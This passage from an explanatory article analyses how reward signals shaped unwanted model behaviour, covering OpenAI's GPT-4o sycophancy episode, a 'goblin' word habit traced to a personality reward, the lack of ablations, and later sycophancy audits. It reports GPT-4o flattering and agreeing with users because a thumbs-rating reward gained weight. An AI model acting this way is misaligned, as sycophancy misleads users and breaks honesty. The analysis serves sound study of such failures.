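Reporting by the New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, suggests that staff warned of the problem more clearly. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, and the team was overruled. In both accounts, test results outweighed staff judgement.

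OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early and publish the known limitations of each update. These changes should make it easier to catch a sycophantic model, but they do not remove the incentive to train one. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts thought a full solution would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

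### One faulty reward and a changed balance

In the goblin case, a single reward had a bias that nobody had noticed and that seems to have been stable. The GPT-4o case is an example of reward volatility caused by changing the mix of signals. It did not require any change in the primary reward, which may have penalised flattery as much as before but counted for less of the total.

The two cases call for different tests. Comparing a reward's scores for responses to the same task could show that it favours creature words, regardless of the other rewards. The same audit might well have shown that the thumbs signal favoured agreement, but the signal's effect on the policy would still have depended on its weight and on the other rewards. Developers can measure that effect only by training with the combined reward and examining the resulting policy.

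The goblin habit is also easier to count than sycophancy. A program can find every "goblin" in a week of responses, but counting sycophantic answers requires someone to judge whether each user deserved the agreement they got. In a personal blog post, Bogdanovici argues that OpenAI noticed the goblins because the word is funny and easy to search for, and that personality training could equally spread habits of argument or a reluctance to be negative. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of such habits, but OpenAI searched for particular words, which would have missed them.

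### What a developer's own account can establish

Only OpenAI could have traced the goblins to one reward or explained GPT-4o's sycophancy, because outsiders have no access to the rewards, the training samples or ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI also chose what to publish. It released the goblin account a day after Wired reported the Codex instruction, according to Mother Jones. The goblin account gives percentage rises and shares but no absolute rates, and the GPT-4o account contains no measurements of sycophancy.

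The larger gap is the lack of an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and repeats the training. In the goblin case, OpenAI could have trained the same model without the Nerdy reward and counted its mentions of creatures. For GPT-4o, testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI names would take eight training runs, which would be expensive, though smaller models might have been informative. The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, because the previous version behaved better. It doesn't show which part of the update was responsible, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an "early assessment".

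Even the role of the thumbs data is unclear. OpenAI's first account describes learning from thumbs ratings as an established practice, but its longer account describes them as an additional reward signal introduced by the update. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before. Some people may also have had a troubling relationship with GPT-4o before the update. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Star (2025), describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

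Independent tests of the goblin habit are small. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post written just before OpenAI's explanation, asked several models for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's account, because naming a favourite word differs from choosing a metaphor in a long answer. A better test would train the habit into an open model under one prompt and check whether it appears under others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits carry over between contexts, includes a "Goblin" case with several system prompts, one of which is OpenAI's instruction against mentioning creatures.

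Researchers have studied overused words such as "delve" for longer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews work on these words and concludes that neither model architecture nor training data explains their overuse, while learning from human feedback fits the pattern. It also cites a follow-up study of a Llama model that gives more direct evidence for the role of human feedback. Wu, Li and colleagues are more cautious about the earlier evidence. They consider preference training a plausible contributor, but its exact mechanism is unsettled.

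*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a self-reinforcing habit that the reward did not appear to favour. Random tokens briefly interrupted the model's reasoning but mostly did not affect the text that followed, so some of these responses still succeeded and earned a reward. Training then made the stray tokens more likely, along with everything else in the response. This supports the part of OpenAI's explanation in which rewarding a response also reinforces a tic it contains. It also means that finding a tic in highly rewarded text does not prove that the reward favours it, which is why the comparison between responses to the same task matters.

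Developers have since begun to measure sycophancy directly. Wu, Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each average covers about 4,000 test investigations. A similar audit could have given OpenAI's testers a score to compare with the A/B results in April 2025, although a score for the finished model does not show which reward produced its behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines which values would make a policy more sycophantic if a judge gave them too much weight during GRPO.
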